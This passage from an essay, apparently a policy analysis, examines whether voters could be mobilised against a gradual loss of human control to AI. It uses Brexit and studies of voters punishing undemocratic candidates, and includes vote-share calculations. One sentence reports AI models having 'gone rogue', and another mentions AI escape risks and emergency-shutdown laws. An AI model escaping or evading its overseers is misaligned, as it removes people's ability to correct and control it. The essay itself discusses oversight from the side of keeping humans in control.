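Feeling a loss of control still seems to have mattered in its own right. According to the University of Manchester's *New EU referendum British Election Study data reveals Brexit insights*, people who believed outside forces controlled their lives were far more likely to vote Leave. Andrew Mamo heard a similar complaint from American voters in 2026.

Many Leave voters also thought the country could take back control without losing much. In Ashcroft's poll, 69% of them said the decision might make the country a bit better or worse off but probably wouldn't make much difference, while 77% of Remain voters feared that the wrong decision could be disastrous. A campaign to keep people in control of AI might likewise do best among voters who don't expect to lose much by it. Such voters could become harder to find as more people come to rely on AI for their work or medical care.

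Leaving the EU returned lawmaking to Britain's Parliament but didn't reduce immigration as many voters had expected. Net migration passed 900,000 a year in 2023. The referendum therefore addressed the underlying complaint but not, for several years, the visible problem that had made people care about it. With AI, governments seem more likely to address the visible problems and leave the underlying one, since they can lower electric bills or protect children from chatbots without affecting who controls important decisions. The EU's critics also had a one-word remedy, "leave", and still didn't win until 23 years after UKIP was founded.

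### How many people would leave their party over democracy

The weakening of democracy also resembles gradual loss of control in that nearly everyone opposes it in principle, and politicians can bring it about in small, legal steps. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) measured how many Americans would vote against a candidate for taking such a step.

In August and September 2018, 1,691 people each made 16 choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature. The candidates varied at random in age, race, profession, party, economic policy, social policy and other traits. In some pairs, one candidate also supported an undemocratic practice, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party, or having a governor ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed. One to three weeks earlier, the vast majority of participants had rated such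 practices as undemocratic.

An undemocratic position lowered a candidate's vote share by 11.7 points, from 50.0% to 38.3%. The loss was 3.5 points when the researchers looked only at combinations of party and policy that are common in real elections. In contests between a Democrat and a Republican, 63.1% of participants chose their own party's candidate when neither candidate took an undemocratic position. That share fell to 54.8% when their own party's candidate took one, a loss of about 13% of those who would otherwise have chosen that candidate.

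Graham and Svolik explain this with a version of the weighted-distance formula:

U_j = −Σ w_k (x_k − p_jk)² − δM_j

The first part is the voter's disagreement with candidate j on policy, as before. M_j measures how undemocratic the candidate is, and δ measures how much the voter minds. Everyone dislikes a higher M, so the formula treats democracy as a valence issue.

Suppose two candidates differ on one policy, measured on a scale from 0 to 10. Voters give the policy a weight of 0.60, and δ, the weight they give to undemocratic behavior, is 2.4. If candidate A is at 6 and candidate B is at 4, everyone above 5 normally prefers A. If A then does something undemocratic with an M of 1, everyone between 5 and 6 switches to B. If the candidates are instead at 8 and 2, only people between 5 and 5.33 switch. Voters mind the act just as much in both cases, but they lose more on policy by switching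 when the candidates are further apart.

Voters would probably weigh control over AI against other issues. If one candidate would let AI systems run a state's welfare office and the other wouldn't, a voter might agree with the second and still vote for the first because of abortion or taxes. Fewer people will switch their vote over AI when the parties are further apart on everything else.

### What later studies add

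Later research has found a similar gap between what people believe and how they vote. Holliday, Iyengar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, analyzed survey answers that 45,095 Americans gave between September 2022 and October 2023. Large majorities in both parties opposed every violation of democratic rules they were asked about, and the most popular one, censoring partisan media, had only 18.5% support. But many of the public's representatives had denied the result of the 2020 presidential election, and their constituents were no more likely than other people to put party above the rules.

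Scoggins (2022) combined earlier conjoint experiments in *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?* and found that people reliably punish undemocratic candidates on average. He warns that this average is misleading for the contests that matter most, because an undemocratic candidate who loses many votes against an equally attractive opponent may lose hardly any against one whose policies the same voters dislike.

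Disapproval can also have effects that don't show up in votes. In experiments with 8,800 Americans, people felt less attached to their own party after learning that it had cheated in an election, though most still wouldn't vote for the other party. If people reacted the same way to a party that handed too much control to AI, it might lose volunteers and enthusiasm before it lost votes.

Evidence from real elections is mixed. *Election-Denying Republican Candidates Underperformed in the 2022 Midterms* (Malzahn and Hall 2024) compared Republicans running for statewide office in the same states. Those who denied the 2020 result received a vote share about 3.2 percentage points lower than those who didn't. The paper found no difference in House races, perhaps because many districts are so partisan. The statewide deniers may have been weaker candidates for other reasons, so denial itself may have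 reduced their vote share by less than 3.2 points.

That figure is close to Graham and Svolik's 3.5 points, but the agreement could be a coincidence. Survey experiments can greatly exaggerate what voters will do. Incerti combined studies of political corruption and found that corrupt candidates lost about 32 points when people chose between invented candidates in surveys, but nothing on average when researchers told voters in real elections about the corruption. Some of those voters may never have read the information, whereas survey respondents have it in front of them and give up nothing by condemning corruption.

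An experiment on AI could copy Graham and Svolik's design. Participants would choose between candidates who each have a party and positions on prices and health care, and who differ on a specific rule, such as whether an AI system may cut off someone's benefits without a person's approval. If 2,000 people made ten choices each, the smallest change in vote share that researchers could detect would be about 2 points, or somewhat more after allowing for the similarity of each person's answers. To test whether messages matter, researchers could have a random half of participants first read about gradual loss of control. A clear result would still need a test in a real campaign.

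### A focusing event

A dramatic failure could get people's attention quickly. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that advanced models had gone rogue. It also describes AI companies bringing a large number of rival plans for superintelligence to Washington, which differed on whether to spread powerful AI widely or contain it. A more harmful incident would probably lead to laws on testing, security and emergency shutdowns.

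Such laws would reduce the risk that an AI system escapes or attacks something. They would do much less about a gradual loss of control, in which every system may work as its owner intends. Voters might even conclude that the government had dealt with the problem.

An event that revealed dependence on AI would point toward a better remedy. Suppose the AI system that processes a state's unemployment claims fails for three weeks, and the officials who used to do the work left years ago. 60,000 people miss their payments, and the governor can't do anything about it. The obvious response would be a law requiring agencies to keep enough trained staff to work without the system. That would preserve some human control, though a legislature could also buy a backup AI system.

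### A concrete stand-in

Campaigners don't have to wait for a disaster if they can attach the issue to something people already worry about. Axios' *AI optimism collides with public fear* (2026) lists Americans' children, power bills and livelihoods. In Michigan, young union members told Mamo that they feared what AI would do to the careers they were just starting, according to Adam Mills of Newsweek. The policy that would satisfy such voters may have little to do with who is in control:

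| Complaint | Possible remedy | Effect on gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Lost income | Payments to people whose jobs AI has replaced | Could worsen it by making people depend on the state as it stops needing their taxes |
| Lost jobs | Required human staff in some kinds of work | Slows it for as long as the rule lasts |
| Harm to children | Age limits on chatbots | Almost none |
| Higher electric bills | Data centers that supply their own power | None |
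| Rejected insurance claims | Appeal to a person who can reverse the decision | Keeps some decisions in human hands |

Jobs are the most promising stand-in for gradual loss of control, since institutions serve people partly because they need their work. But requiring companies to keep human staff is expensive, and companies in other states or countries could undercut those that comply. Rules about AI-related layoffs would also be hard to enforce because, as Mamo pointed out, it can be difficult to tell when automation caused a layoff. He said he didn't think anyone had a robust set of policies yet.

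Children's safety is easier to campaign on but less directly related to gradual loss of control. It could still help indirectly if Congress created an agency to protect children from chatbots and later gave it more to do. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, said at the same Newsweek event that he understood the idea of starting with children but feared there wasn't time. He wanted a federal agency that could evaluate AI systems before companies release them. Such an agency could at least check whether people would be able to overrule a system, which age limits don't address.

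### A party or candidate who takes up the issue

A presidential candidate could play UKIP's role. In the week of the dispute over Anthropic, Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland and a possible candidate in 2028, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Voters need no technical knowledge to understand this argument, and because it comes from the Book of Genesis, it might appeal to religious Republicans as well. A lawsuit made public an old Anthropic slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and an opponent who defended AI companies would also have to answer for it.

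Moore's remark includes a principle but no remedy, and hardly any politician would say that robots should have dominion. To give voters a choice between candidates, he would have to propose something that others oppose. He could say that a person must be able to reverse any AI decision about someone's freedom, income or medical care, and that the government would pay for the extra staff. Some opponents would object to the cost and others to the delays.

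A candidacy is the only one of these routes that could combine several remedies in one program, including federal limits on AI systems that build their successors. But candidates also have the strongest reason to stop at a slogan. If "people, not robots" wins applause in Iowa, adding a detailed staffing rule would only create opponents. Voters and journalists could test the slogan by asking which decisions the candidate would take back from AI and what that would cost.

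A losing candidate could also change policy. If someone won 15% in early Democratic primaries mainly on this issue, the nominee might adopt part of the program, as Cameron adopted the Brexit referendum. A weak version of the program would be enough to end the challenge unless the candidate's supporters kept asking for more.

### A ballot measure on delegation to AI

A ballot measure would let people vote on control over AI without weighing it against a candidate's other positions. In a state that allows citizens' initiatives, it might read, "No state agency may deny a benefit, license or parole based on an AI system's decision unless a named official has reviewed the case and can reverse the decision."

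Of the four routes, this one leads most directly to a policy about control, because people would be voting on delegation itself. The policy can still fail in practice. An official who has to review 300 cases in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, and will soon approve whatever the system recommends. A better measure would limit the number of cases per official and require tests with planted errors to show whether officials were checking.

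A state measure also couldn't address most causes of gradual loss of control. It could bind the state's own agencies, and perhaps insurers and employers in the state, but not the army, federal agencies or AI companies' research. Businesses might move work elsewhere. Much of the result would also depend on the wording, since opponents would warn of slower benefits and higher taxes, and support for human control might fall well below 80% once it involved tradeoffs.

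A ballot measure might still influence candidates. Reporters would ask every candidate for governor how they planned to vote on it, and each would have to answer yes or no to a specific rule. That would give voters who care about the issue the information they now lack.

### How many voters it would take

With the inputs from the first invented example, a 2-point change in a candidate's margin requires a large number of concerned voters. In that example, 40% of the people who prefer one party on AI don't already vote for it, a quarter of those switch, and the net direction is 60%. If 80% of the people who give the issue weight see a difference between the candidates, the required share W is

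W = 2% ÷ (0.80 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.60 × 2) ≈ 21%

The result changes greatly with the share who see a difference, and with how many of them are still available to switch:

| See a difference | Don't already vote that way | Must give the issue weight |
|---|---|---|
| 45%, as in Pew's July survey | 40% | 37% |
| 80% | 40% | 21% |
| 80% | 20% | 42% |

A clear difference between the candidates cuts the required share from 37% to 21% if nothing else changes. But if that difference also leads people to join the party they agree with, or to adopt their party's view, it could halve the number of voters available to switch. The required share would then be 42%, higher than the original 37%.

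How far off 21% is depends on what counts as giving the issue weight. In AP-NORC's October poll, 35% put AI among the most important issues in their vote. That would be enough if any concern about AI counted, but probably few of them were thinking of a gradual loss of control.

The obvious objection is that many elections could be decided by a shift of far less than 2 points. If only 1% of voters gave the issue weight and 80% of them saw a difference between the candidates, the margin would change by about 0.1 points, or about 3,800 votes in a state where four million people vote, which would rarely change the result. If 5% gave it weight, the margin would change by almost half a point, enough to decide a very close Senate race. Malzahn and Hall counted 20 statewide races in 2022 in which the winner got less than 53% of the two-party vote, but reversing most of those would have taken a shift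 of more than half a point.

Swaying a primary can take fewer concerned voters than swaying a general election, because nobody has to leave their party. Suppose 5% of a primary's voters give the issue weight, and 80% of them see a difference between the candidates on it. Suppose also that half of those who see a difference don't already support the candidate they prefer on AI, and that 60% of that half switch. If the switches favor one candidate by a net 80%, the margin changes by 1.9 points. Turnout is also usually low in primaries, so an organized group can become a larger share of the electorate by showing up.

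Graham and Svolik's results give reason not to expect too much from primaries. An undemocratic candidate lost 13.3 points against an opponent from the same party, only slightly more than the 10.4 points lost against one from the other party. Voters were also most forgiving of candidates from their own party, and in most states a party's own voters choose its nominee. Voters might treat control over AI differently, because neither party has yet given its supporters a reason to excuse a candidate who would hand decisions to machines.

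An issue public of committed voters could have more influence than either calculation suggests if politicians believed its members would switch their votes. It would have to organize around loss of control, because a group that formed over electric bills would have no reason to punish a senator who lowered those bills but let AI systems run the welfare office.
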